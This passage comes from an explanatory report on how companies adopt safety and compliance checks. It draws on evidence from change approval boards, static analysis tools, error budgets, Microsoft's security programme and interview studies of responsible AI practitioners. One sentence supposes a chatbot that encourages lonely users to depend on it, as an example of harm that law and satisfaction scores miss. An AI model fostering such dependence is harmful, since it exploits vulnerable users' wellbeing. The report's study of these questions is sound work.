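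Observers still disagree about how much workers gained from this. In *Democratic taylorism*, Paul Adler notes that some praised the teamwork and problem-solving, while others saw harder work and "management by stress". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* compares NUMMI with Uddevalla, a Volvo plant in Sweden. Adler and Robert Cole had argued that NUMMI was better at turning what individuals learned into improvements for the whole plant. A critic replied that they had looked only at assembly teams and presented no data on learning over time.

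### Safety clutter

Unnecessary safety procedures take time from other work until someone removes them. In 2018 Rae, Provan and colleagues used the term *safety clutter* for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer. In *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues summarise three ways it accumulates: people duplicate an existing activity, apply a rule outside the setting it was meant for, or specify a simple task in too much detail. At an AI company, two departments might ask for the same test results on different forms, or a small interface change might have to go through the review designed for a new model.

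Rae and colleagues also explained why clutter persists. Adding a safety task is easier than removing one. Accidents often prompt additions, but occasions to review old tasks are rare. Suppose a company adds a half-hour step to its launch review after each of six incidents a year and never removes any. After three years, every launch takes nine hours longer, even though each step seemed reasonable when it was added.

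Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with construction safety specialists and visited 11 building sites. They divide clutter into useful activities that are poorly designed or used, which a redesign could fix, and activities that have little value however people carry them out. Obsolete rules are in the second group. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) quotes a safety coordinator on one such rule: "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now."

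Removing clutter has risks, since a step that seems useless may prevent a rare accident. Raheemy and colleagues say that researchers still need more evidence that clutter causes serious injuries. The Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a study of highly repetitive work at Logan Water, an Australian utility. The study found that safety paperwork had little to do with keeping crews safe, and that removing clutter raised productivity. Paperwork may matter more where the work is unfamiliar. Before removing a step, an AI company could plant faults in test launches and see whether reviewers catch as many without it.

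### What separated the programmes that lasted

Who started a programme does not reliably predict whether it lasted. An executive started the carmaker's successful effort to speed up production, and three members of staff started Lima's successful maintenance programme. Quality circles relied on workers' ideas and usually faded, but the carmaker's design process, which came from management, also failed.

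Authority to change the work is a better guide. Quality circles lacked it, while Scanlon groups and NUMMI's teams had some. Companies seem reluctant to grant it even when they value their employees' ideas. Rosett and Rosett studied firms whose quality teams were winners or finalists in a national competition between 1992 and 1998. These firms involved employees in solving problems twice as often as they handed over authority. Rosett and Rosett attribute the difference to the higher costs of monitoring and of changing the company. But authority at the top was not enough for the carmaker's design process, because the executive who could order engineers to follow it did not give them the time it required.

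The evidence on time is stronger, because a lack of time damaged both programmes that people liked and programmes they resented. Lima's managers accepted six months of higher costs, while the carmaker's engineers had to learn the new process while still meeting their old deadlines. A compliance team that wants to add a four-hour check could make time for it by naming four hours of existing work that engineers may stop doing, or by getting an executive to postpone the launch.

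Pay and promotion probably matter too, since people often neglected work that earned them no credit. But none of these cases involved a change to rewards alone, so they don't show how much difference that would make.

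## Security and reliability checks in software companies

Any change to a running software system can cause an outage or open a security hole, so software companies have tried many ways of catching bad changes. They also log their changes, warnings and failures, which researchers can count. Many engineers who build AI products use the same tools and go through the same approvals.

### Who approves a change

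In many companies, a change advisory board must approve significant changes before they go live. The board is separate from the team that wrote the change, so it resembles a compliance-imposed control. The main alternative is peer review, where a colleague on the same team reads and approves the code. Regulations often require someone other than the author to approve a change, and peer review can also meet that requirement.

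DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* is the usual evidence against boards. DORA is a research group at Google Cloud, and DevOps is the practice of having the people who write software work closely with the people who run it. Almost 1,000 respondents reported how often their organisation released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly staff restored service after a failure, and what share of changes caused failures. DORA sorted the respondents into four groups, from low performers (12%) to elite performers (20%).

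In DORA's survey, respondents whose organisations required approval from a board or senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those who knew the steps of the approval process and were confident of getting through them in time were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. DORA recommends replacing boards with peer review and automated tests, but neither figure compares boards with peer review directly. The two groups can also overlap, since a company can have a board whose process everyone understands.

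The first figure is also weaker evidence against boards than it seems. If half of the respondents had boards or similar approvals, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with about 7% of the others. Most organisations with boards would still be outside the lowest group. Two of the four measures concern speed, and waiting for a board takes time, so some association with low performance follows from how performance is measured.

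The share of changes that fail better indicates whether approval boards protect anyone. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. The book *Accelerate* also reports no correlation and concludes that external approval is worse than no approval process. Its lead author, Nicole Forsgren, also led the 2019 survey. DORA's explanation, which its data supported, is that slow approvals lead teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier.

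A survey taken at one point in time can't establish that boards cause any of this. DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so boards may be most common where software was already unreliable. Respondents also described their own organisations, and DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. These channels favour people who already know about DevOps and may therefore dislike boards.

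DORA has kept to its advice since then. Its guidance page, *Streamlining change approval*, repeats the finding but cites only the 2019 report for it. DORA's *Core Model*, a summary of the group's research, lists streamlined change approval among the capabilities that predict better performance. The guidance still gives boards a role in coordinating teams and in decisions that trade speed against business risk. Releasing an AI model despite a worrying test result would be such a decision.

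Evidence from records of actual changes is more mixed. In *Implementing technology change*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those the firms classed as major. The firms' change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The regulator questioned whether such boards provide much assurance.

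A board that rejects nothing may still be useful if teams fix their changes before the meeting. The figures on emergency changes give a stronger reason to doubt that full reviews help. Firms shorten their reviews for these changes, yet only 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly below the rate for changes in general. But the FCA points out that an incident was often already open for the problem the change was meant to fix, so staff may not have recorded a new one.

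The same data give some support to formal oversight. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had fewer incidents per change than firms with newer ones. Firms that released smaller changes more often also had fewer incidents per change. The averages imply a sample of only about 25 to 30 firms, so a few unusual ones could have produced either pattern. Still, the results suggest that a company can have both stable oversight and frequent small releases.

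### Whether engineers had a say

None of these figures show whether engineers helped design the approval process. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) covers this question in a survey of more than 2,400 people. Among firms where employees had a lot of influence over the process, 39% had highly effective change management, compared with 7% of firms where they had little.

That gap probably overstates the benefit. Puppet and CircleCI, which sell tools for automating software work, gave firms higher effectiveness scores for needing only one approval, having short waits and requiring little documentation, so firms with heavy approvals scored lower by definition. The score also included employees' opinions of whether the process reduced risk, and people who enjoyed having a say may have rated it generously.

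The survey also shows that staff opinions of their firm's process can be unreliable. One group of firms combined heavy approvals with extensive automation. Their staff rated their process higher than any other group did, yet they reported low success in making changes and said that people often bypassed the process or approved changes without properly considering them. Staff in engineering-driven firms, which relied on automation and approval by the team itself, had the most success but rated their process lower. Puppet and CircleCI suggest that firms releasing hundreds of changes a week have frequent failures even when the failure rate is low.

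In a third group, which relied on manual approvals and little automation, employees had the least say. They tended to accept the process, although evasion should have been common if people evade rules because outsiders imposed them. Their firms still had poor results, so following an imposed process faithfully did not make it effective.

The 2019 DORA survey also asked how new working methods had spread through each organisation. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

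| How the methods spread | Low performers | Medium | High | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up or grassroots | 29% | 39% | 46% | 46% |
| Communities of practice | 24% | 51% | 47% | 57% |
| Central group of experts | 34% | 34% | 20% | 24% |
| Whole organisation at once | 19% | 19% | 11% | 9% |

Better performers were more likely to report grassroots efforts and communities of practice, in which people who do similar work share what they learn. Nearly half of the elite performers reported grassroots efforts, but so did more than a quarter of the low performers. The pattern fits the case for engineer-led change, though engineers in well-run companies may simply have more time to start something. The changes were also mostly methods for releasing software faster, which engineers want anyway.

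### The same warnings in a different place

Static analysis tools examine code for faults without running it. They are a useful test case because a company can change how it delivers their warnings without changing who wrote the tool. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes what happened when Facebook changed how it delivered warnings from a tool called Infer.

At first, Infer ran every night on the entire codebase of Facebook's Android app and produced a list of faults. Its makers assigned 20 to 30 faults to the developers they thought best able to fix them. The developers acted on almost none, although the makers believed fewer than 20% were false alarms. The makers then had Infer comment during code review, when a developer submits a change for colleagues to read. Developers fixed more than 70% of the faults it reported there.

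Infer's analysis and rate of false alarms were the same in the nightly reports and in code review. The same specialists built it in both cases, so developers' ownership of the tool can't explain the improvement. Developers told Distefano and colleagues that the nightly reports had forced them to drop one problem and recall the details of another. In code review, they were already thinking about the code in question. A warning about a change they had just written was also much more likely to be relevant to them than one about old code, whose author might have left the company.

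The jump in the fix rate reflects both where developers saw the warnings and the age of the faults. In code review, Infer normally reported only faults that the new change introduced, while the nightly list covered code already in use. Some of those older faults may have seemed harmless because nobody had noticed them causing trouble.

Facebook still had the problem with warnings that could only arrive after code was merged. *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that engineers usually received these warnings as items on a task list, and one engineer could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting. Important warnings got lost among trivial ones. An AI company that sends safety test results to engineers as tickets two weeks after a training run should expect a similar problem.

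### Three failures at Google

Google's experience shows that putting warnings in code review isn't enough. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get developers to use a tool called FindBugs. In 2006 a small team published its nightly results on a dashboard, which few developers visited. The team then filed reports on the most important faults. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed reports on 1,746, but only 640 faults were fixed.

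The third attempt put the warnings in code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. Developers lost confidence in them because too many seemed wrong or pointless. Each developer could also choose which warnings to see, so colleagues working on the same code saw different ones. Google dropped the integration when it replaced its code review tool in 2011.

Google's Tricorder system shows warnings in code review, and developers can click "Not useful" on any of them. The click files a complaint with the team responsible for that check. If more than about 10% of responses to a check are complaints, the Tricorder team switches it off until the responsible team improves it. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, compared with about 250 daily clicks on "Not useful".

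Complaints could improve a check even when the developer was mistaken. One check warned about code that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported that the warning was wrong, though it was always correct. The developers did not realise that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team added this to the warning message, and the complaints stopped. Adler and Borys would call this internal transparency. A compliance team could also use complaints to find out which of its instructions people misunderstand.

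Tricorder also let engineers write checks themselves. Of its 146 analysers, 125 came from outside the team that ran it. Sadowski and colleagues explain that specialists in code analysis often don't know which faults matter most in a particular product, while engineers tend to write a check after spending hours on a fault that it would have caught. The 125 contributed analysers are direct evidence that engineers will volunteer checks when it is easy. They are not evidence that engineers obey their own checks more than other people's, since most developers at Google had written none of the checks they saw.

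### What developers' complaints leave out

The 10% limit depends on whether developers find warnings worth acting on, because Sadowski and colleagues deliberately count a correct warning as a false alarm if the developer takes no action. The limit keeps developers' trust, but it could remove a valuable safety check. In an invented example, a check produces 16 false alarms and 4 warnings about real leaks of private data. If each false alarm wastes 15 minutes, developers lose 4 hours. If each leak would have taken 50 hours to fix, the check saves 200 hours, but developers would still have good reason to call most of its warnings useless.

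Because security and privacy faults can be serious, Facebook accepted more false alarms from Zoncolan, a tool that looks for them, than from tools that give advice on style. Zoncolan's warnings about new code went to a security engineer on call, who could comment on the change if necessary. Security engineers also searched its results for faults in existing code and passed important ones to the product teams. Distefano and colleagues report that Zoncolan detected 43.3% of severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outsiders.

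The product engineers therefore avoided most of the false alarms, but specialists without a product to launch decided which warnings mattered. An AI company could use the same arrangement for tests of dangerous capabilities, where missing a danger is much worse than spending an hour on a false alarm.

Google also made some checks compulsory. Developers ignored warnings from the compiler, the program that turns code into working software, so Google turned certain warnings into errors that stopped the software from being built. Before switching on an error, the team responsible found every instance of the problem in Google's code and sent the code's owners a suggested fix. In a survey of developers who had received these fixes, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral, and 2% responded negatively.

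According to Sadowski and colleagues, managers at Google typically did not require engineers to use static analysis tools. But checks that stopped code from compiling were compulsory for developers, regardless of who decided to add them. These checks were acceptable partly because Google allowed no false alarms at this stage and because the people imposing them had done most of the initial work. A compliance team that wants a new document for every model could likewise fill in the first version for each existing model itself.

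### Error budgets

Engineers at Google also designed a rule that can stop releases altogether. Beyer and colleagues describe it in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A service has a target for how much of the time it must work, and the remainder is its error budget:

allowed downtime = (1 − target) × length of the period

A 30-day period has 43,200 minutes, so an availability target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, and a target of 99.99% allows only 4.3. The team can keep releasing new features while some of this error budget remains. Once it has used up the budget, it stops releasing them until the service is back within its target, although it can still make urgent repairs.

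Suppose a team has a 99.9% uptime target, measured over the previous 30 days, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime. One careless change causes a 25-minute outage on day 3, and another causes a 20-minute outage on day 12. The total is then 45 minutes, so releases stop. They can resume three weeks later, on day 33, when the first outage no longer counts.

This changes the incentives in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because skipping a check now puts later launches at risk. The rule also removes much of the argument about whether a release is safe enough, because both sides have agreed on the limit beforehand and the monitoring system counts the minutes.

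Error budgets only partly meet the definition of an engineer-led process. At Google, reliability engineers are often a separate group from the developers whose releases stop when the budget runs out, so some developers may see the freeze as another team's rule. Managers also have to enforce the freeze when an important launch is waiting. The book is Google's own account and does not compare similar services with and without error budgets, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

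Error budgets suit failures that are frequent, measurable and tolerable in small amounts. An AI company could set one for minor privacy leaks or for harmful answers to ordinary users. It couldn't sensibly set one for help with biological weapons, because the first failure might be a catastrophe and pausing releases afterward would be too late.

### Microsoft's compulsory programme

Microsoft took a more top-down approach. In January 2002, after computer worms spread through its products, Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. The Windows division then stopped most feature work for about two months while thousands of engineers took training and searched their code for weaknesses. Microsoft developed this work into its Security Development Lifecycle, which it made compulsory in 2004 for products exposed to the internet or handling sensitive data.

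Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle required product teams to work out how someone might attack their software, use approved analysis tools, and pass a final review by the central security team before release. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who helped create the programme, reported early results in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). Windows 2000 had 62 security bulletins rated critical or important in the year after its release, while Windows Server 2003, which had gone through the company's security push, had 24 in its first year.

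The comparison comes from the company that made both products, which were released three years apart. A bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities, and the number found depends on how hard outsiders look. Windows Server 2003 was released before the Lifecycle became compulsory, so the figures are better evidence for the push and the methods that grew out of it than for the later mandate. Some of the improvement came from switching off features that attackers could use, which makes software safer even if nobody finds more faults in the code.

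Even so, the fall is large, and it followed an order from the top. Microsoft's engineers had to join the push, but executives stopped other work to give them time for it, which the carmaker's engineers in the previous section did not get. The requirements also came from security engineers who understood the attacks. An AI company that copied only the sign-off, which is cheaper than two months of stopped work, would not give its engineers that time.

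### Workarounds and security champions

When an official rule doesn't fit the work, employees may replace it with one of their own. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational organisation and found that some cared about security but thought they couldn't follow the security policy and still do their jobs. Rather than ignore security, these employees devised alternatives, which security staff and senior managers usually didn't know about. Kirlappos and colleagues called these practices *shadow security*.

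An engineer who needs to send sensitive test data to a colleague, for example, might encrypt the file and send it another way because the approved system takes a week to grant access. An audit would record a violation, even though the engineer took some care to protect the data. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend studying such workarounds to design rules that people can follow. The task force in Adler and Borys's article did much the same when it found engineers secretly skipping steps.

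Interviews can't show how safe the workarounds are, and employees may not know which risks the original rule addressed. If an AI company restricts access to an unreleased model, an engineer who shares a login with one trusted colleague defeats the restriction, even with a good reason. The company should treat the sharing as evidence that its access system is too slow, but making the shared login official would be unwise.

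Many companies try to prevent these conflicts by appointing security champions, engineers in product teams who take on some security work and keep in touch with the central security team. Some have copied the idea for responsible AI. Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017), in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture*, analysed 608 survey responses from a large company and found that employees' attitudes to security policy varied greatly. They criticise the common practice of choosing champions to explain existing policy to colleagues. They think employees who question the policy can be just as useful, because they can tell the security team where it doesn't work.

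A champion who can get a bad rule changed makes a compliance-imposed control at least partly engineer-led, while one who only passes on instructions does not. The survey relied on employees' own reports of their attitudes and behaviour, so it can't show whether either kind of champion reduces security failures.

Some indirect evidence suggests that closer contact between security staff and engineers helps. Puppet and CircleCI found that 45% of companies that had fully integrated security into software development could repair critical vulnerabilities within a day, compared with 25% of those with little integration. These figures are also self-reported, and integration involves much more than security champions.

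## What AI practitioners say in interviews and surveys

AI companies rarely publish records of how their staff use safety checks, so researchers mostly ask the people who work there. These studies cover responsible AI (RAI) more than tests for dangerous capabilities. A typical subject is whether anyone checks a hiring tool for bias against women before launch. The interviews can show why people propose, tolerate or avoid checks, but not how many faults a check prevents.

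### 161 studies without a direct comparison

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. Interviews were used in 106 of them, with an average of 27 people each. Surveys were used in 28, with an average of about 200 respondents, and workshops of about 12 people in 26. Some studies combined these methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work.

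Deng and colleagues report no study that compares how readily staff adopt processes proposed by engineers with how readily they adopt those imposed by others. They do not say what the two controlled experiments in their review tested, but they would probably have mentioned such a comparison, since they discuss the adoption of responsible AI tools and policies at length. An engineer can tell an interviewer why they skipped an imposed check, but neither can know whether the engineer would have done it if a colleague had proposed it.

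Surveys can also make adoption look wider than it is. In a 2025 survey of product managers, about 80% reported at least one responsible AI practice, and even an easy one counted. Only 14.2% reported adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

### From individual advocates to official roles

The individual advocates who did most of the early RAI work had little support. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on RAI projects. The interviewees most often struggled with a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs against performance, and incentives that worked against them. Their companies tended to act only under outside pressure. In another early study that Deng and colleagues cite, organisations told some staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of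 looking for harmful bias.

Deng and colleagues report that, besides dedicated roles, studies published since 2023 describe steering committees, internal audits and risk limits that a tool must meet before release. Some specialists have built permanent systems for fairness testing. One study found that some developers had made a habit of using fairness toolkits, especially where their employer helped them learn how.

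Most of this evidence compares different people at different companies, so differences between them could explain some of the change. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But people's views about what is important are only loosely related to what they do before a launch.

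Requiring fairness testing did not always make it routine. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, Deng and colleagues found that organisations often made it compulsory but rarely provided systematic support or assigned anyone with the necessary expertise, and staff went on improvising. This is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, and it occurred where outside pressure was strongest.

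Resources have also lagged behind the new job titles. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give RAI work a lower priority than other AI development. Companies assign engineers to building models first. Some practitioners said colleagues avoided RAI work because other projects had more resources. Start-ups have the most trouble, since they may run out of money before anyone raises the issue of bias. Studies from 2024 and 2025 describe some improvement in staffing, but RAI teams remain much smaller than the teams whose work they check.

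The figure of 120 refers to studies, not companies. Many of the interviewees worked on RAI themselves, and specialists in any field usually think their employer assigns too few people to it. But the complaint has persisted from 2019 to 2025 across many kinds of company, so it is unlikely to come from only a few unhappy teams.

### Persuading a product team

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mainly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Most interviewees were more like embedded safety staff than the product engineers who would have to carry out a check. They had ideas for safer products but needed other people to act on them.

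Product teams were usually friendly to ethics staff, but objected when a recommendation threatened the schedule. One former employee of a large company described the typical response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product managers controlled the time and much of the money, so ethics staff sometimes had to ask them to pay for a new dataset out of the project's budget.

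Persuading product teams took skill. One interviewee almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with them and instead said she was there to help them make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure the right people were in the room when he presented his results. Advice could change a product's direction while the team was still planning it, but many teams asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when following it meant rushing to make changes before the deadline.

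Ethics staff put more effort into teams that cared about the work and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. The selection problem therefore also occurs within a single company, and the products most likely to cause harm may never go through a voluntary review.

Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that each team had its own standards and launch reviews, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, so his confidence in his team's process was poor evidence that it worked. Other managers may not have known whom to consult. The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of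 an RAI or AI ethics team at their company.

Several interviewees who had tried persuasion wanted mandatory processes. One said her team needed leaders to require early reviews and give ethics staff the authority to insist on changes before launch. A small minority worked at companies that already required an impact assessment at the start of development and had a committee to review sensitive products, and they mostly approved of this. Interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists, which they did not expect to fix anything directly, although a worrying answer could prompt someone to bring in an expert. But these are mainly the views of people who would run the reviews. Only four of the 25 interviews were with people who worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, so the study provides little evidence of how product engineers would feel.

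Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 American professionals for *Minimum Viable Ethics*, when RAI programmes were more mature. Many had made their work part of the release process and built tools and documents that other teams could reuse. Yet these often failed to change the product. The ethics professionals had no authority over it and found it hard to argue for preventing harms that had not happened yet, and product teams had their own goals and deadlines. A company in this position has made progress on formal adoption, and perhaps on routine use, without necessarily making its products safer.

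### Burdens from below and from above

In *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) looked more directly at where responsible AI work comes from. Between April and June 2022 they interviewed 23 people from 10 organisations, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy staff. Eight had started or experienced bottom-up efforts. One programme manager called the people behind such efforts "responsible innovation vigilantes".

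The volunteers could choose problems that mattered for their own product, an advantage that the local-knowledge argument predicts. They also had to learn the subject, teach their colleagues and do their normal jobs. Managers often treated the extra work as administration, if they recognised it at all. The processes depended on volunteers who were free to stop, and two people said they had given up their RAI responsibilities because they couldn't keep up with those and their normal jobs.

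Not all of these volunteers were enthusiastic. A product manager at an energy company took on the work when a future compliance requirement seemed likely and nobody else wanted it, because "somebody had to do it". This effort was nominally bottom-up, but the prospect of an imposed rule prompted it.

Proposals from development teams could also be dropped. One team was building a model to manage street lighting and wanted to prioritize areas with more crime so that they would not be left dark. The client objected that vandals would only break the lights again and create a backlog of repairs, and the team dropped the idea. Interviews can uncover failed proposals like this one, which are otherwise little documented.

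In top-down programmes, management had usually chosen the issues before engineers became involved. An engineer who worked on conversation analysis said that by the time a project reached them, "the ethics of it was cleared". Because executives already supported work on these issues, engineers did not have to argue for it, and it could extend across the whole organisation. But management favoured the issues that mattered most to the business, such as customers' trust, and teams had little room to raise problems specific to their own models.

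Some ethnic groups have a higher risk of certain conditions, so an accurate health model should flag their members more often. One participant, discussing a health project, warned that someone who applied a fairness rule without knowing this could mistake a correct prediction for bias. But a team could use the same explanation to excuse a biased model, so someone with medical knowledge and no stake in the launch would have to check that claim.

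Engineers may also know their product well and still choose a poor remedy. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that practitioners lacked expertise or training for responsible AI work, including people whose job it was. In one study, some participants tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the sex column from the data. This often fails because other details, such as a person's occupation, can reveal much the same information. Many compliance staff, by contrast, told researchers that they felt unprepared to turn broad goals into instructions an engineer could carry out.

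A manager who ran a central responsible AI programme at a large technology company gave the closest thing to a direct comparison. Some teams came willingly, with a list of possible harms and ideas for dealing with them. Others came because someone had told them to. These teams had thought much less about the subject and needed longer conversations. Varanasi and Goyal do not report which teams built safer products.

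The willing teams had prepared before the programme was involved, so the contrast does not show that voluntary reviews work better. The teams required to take part may have gained more, since they had more to improve. If the company made the review optional, probably only the willing teams would attend.

The people who run central programmes seem to believe that the source of a criticism matters. One of them wrote controversial discussion prompts "in the voice of their own team", so that the challenge would not appear to come from the central programme. Team members then had to defend their choices to each other instead of to an outsider. Varanasi and Goyal present this as a useful technique but did not test whether the same prompts worked less well under the programme's name.

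### What people say they are rewarded for

The earlier example of the four-hour check assumed that engineers get credit for launching on time but not for checking. The interviews suggest that this fairly describes many jobs, although nobody has measured how many. According to Ali and colleagues, leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind, and companies judged and promoted staff by their contribution to a few central measures, such as revenue or monthly users. One interviewee said that however much people wanted to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way".

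These measures also put the burden of proof on people trying to reduce harm. An intern at a company that made money from users' attention had to show that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence, partly because the company's data systems were not built to produce it. Without that proof, the company continued to favour whatever increased use. Some product teams also assumed that a fairness fix would make their model less accurate, although the interviewee who dealt with this objection most had not found that it did.

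Raising a concern could also carry personal risks. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected that he would have to expose a problem near launch and would have no protection if he did. Others said that people from marginalised backgrounds felt more pressure to speak up and faced more hostility when they did. Frequent reorganisations added to the difficulty, because a change of team could undo the relationships that ethics staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months.

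Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, likewise found that practitioners were highly motivated but often had limited resources, and urged company leaders to create suitable incentives. The performance targets for documentation mentioned earlier are one such incentive. In the two studies that Deng and colleagues cite, these targets kept some practitioners doing this laborious work. In studies from before 2023, people usually documented their work only if they were personally motivated to, and many didn't document it at all.

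Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this, since the targets rewarded a task that had previously earned nothing. The evidence is modest, though. Designated specialists often do this work, and they may not have had to choose between meeting the target and earning a launch bonus, as a product engineer would. The studies also did not count how many faults the better documents helped people find.

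Targets are harder to set for fairness or safety itself. When one practitioner recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, they asked him what score they needed to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%. There was often no good answer. Engineers with deadlines can reasonably ask this, but once they reach an arbitrary score, they have no further reason to look for problems. Several ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they were focusing on defining such measures because their companies rewarded little else, which left less time for the work they wanted to measure.

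### Regulation as an argument for insiders

Deng and colleagues identify four ways practitioners try to win support for responsible AI work. They can make the work easier to do, point to long-term profit and reputation, show that customers want it, or cite the law. The legal argument works particularly well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. It can also work before a law is in force. Companies have written policies and created roles because they expected regulation.

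This makes it harder to divide processes into engineer-led and compliance-imposed ones. Suppose an engineer has wanted a privacy test for two years, and executives agree to fund it only after a new law passes. The compliance team then makes the engineer's test compulsory for every product. A survey that put this process in only one category would miss either the engineer's role in designing it or the law's role in getting it funded.

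Engineers may come to regard a check as a normal part of their job partly because a law required it years earlier. In four surveys that asked practitioners to rank responsible AI concerns, privacy came first, which Deng and colleagues connect to existing privacy laws. Of the 23 people Varanasi and Goyal interviewed, 18 said they were comfortable discussing privacy and security, because these were established and had dedicated teams. One researcher said that teams dealt with privacy before fairness or explainability.

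Teams also put off less familiar problems, which may be just as important, because they had no standard way to measure them. Engineers' priorities may differ from the public's. One survey cited by Deng and colleagues found that the American public gave more weight than AI practitioners to transparency, accountability and privacy. A process that suits the engineers who designed it can therefore neglect what the people affected by the product care about most.

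Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics professionals could win changes by appealing to regulation or product quality, but that these arguments did little for concerns that fitted neither. For instance, a chatbot that encourages lonely users to depend on it might break no law and score well on customer satisfaction. They call the narrow range of work that these arguments can support "minimum viable ethics."

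Researchers disagree about whether vague laws help or hinder people inside companies. Rakova and colleagues describe research on corporate privacy by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found that ambiguity gave companies' privacy professionals more power because companies relied on their judgement. Deng and colleagues cite work on American discrimination law by Lauren Edelman, who found that companies responded to ambiguous rules by setting up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even when little else changed.

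The two findings are compatible if the result depends on how much authority the professionals have. A privacy officer who reports to the board can use a vague law to demand real changes, while someone who has to plead for an hour of product managers' time will probably get only paperwork. Most of the ethics staff in these interviews were in the second group. That may be why Ali and colleagues found strong support for clearer legal standards, and for financial penalties to make executives take them seriously. Their interviewees also feared that uniform rules, such as requiring every platform to collect data on its users' race or sex, could backfire.

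### Whose accounts these are

| Study | Interviewees | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | People in industry working on RAI projects |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current or former RAI staff |
| Varanasi and Goyal | 23 | 5 engineers, 5 product or programme managers, 5 policy staff and 8 others |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | American AI ethics professionals, some of them software engineers |

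Nearly everyone in these four studies already worked on responsible AI in some way. They knew the subject, but engineers who regard safety reviews as a nuisance were unlikely to take part. Much of what the studies report about engineers' motives therefore comes from colleagues who were trying to change engineers' behaviour. Those colleagues may underestimate engineers' good reasons for refusing a check, such as having seen it produce only false alarms.

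Fear of their employers also kept some people from taking part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or their company's legal advice, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. The most secretive companies are probably under-represented, and it is hard to guess whether their safety processes are better or worse than average.

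The question researchers ask can also bias the answers. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies, including 10 scientists or engineers, an unusually high share. But the study aimed to learn from past successes, so interviewees could explain what seemed to have persuaded a company, but not how often the same approach had failed elsewhere.

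Most of the 161 studies concern companies in North America and Europe, and only nine included participants from Asia. Most also deal with older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Varanasi and Goyal finished their interviews months before ChatGPT was released. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies building large generative models, and they say researchers should study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Engineers at these companies may be under more pressure to launch quickly than anyone interviewed was, and may also have far more reason to fear what an unchecked model could do.

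## AI safety processes designed with the people who use them

Participatory redesign means changing a process together with the people who carry it out and giving them a real say in the result. It usually begins with someone watching how people use the current process and finding where it fails. Designers and users then draft a new version together, try it on real work and revise it.

Experience with checklists in aviation and surgery suggests that involving users in the design of safety processes may be worthwhile. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes research on airline checklists that began after pilots' misuse of them contributed to several crashes in the 1980s. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots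 skipped items they considered redundant, or combined several, and missed critical actions. A 2012 review of surgical checklists found that staff used them more, and that they worked better, when staff had helped design and introduce them, though hospitals that involve their staff may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

### A fairness checklist and 48 practitioners

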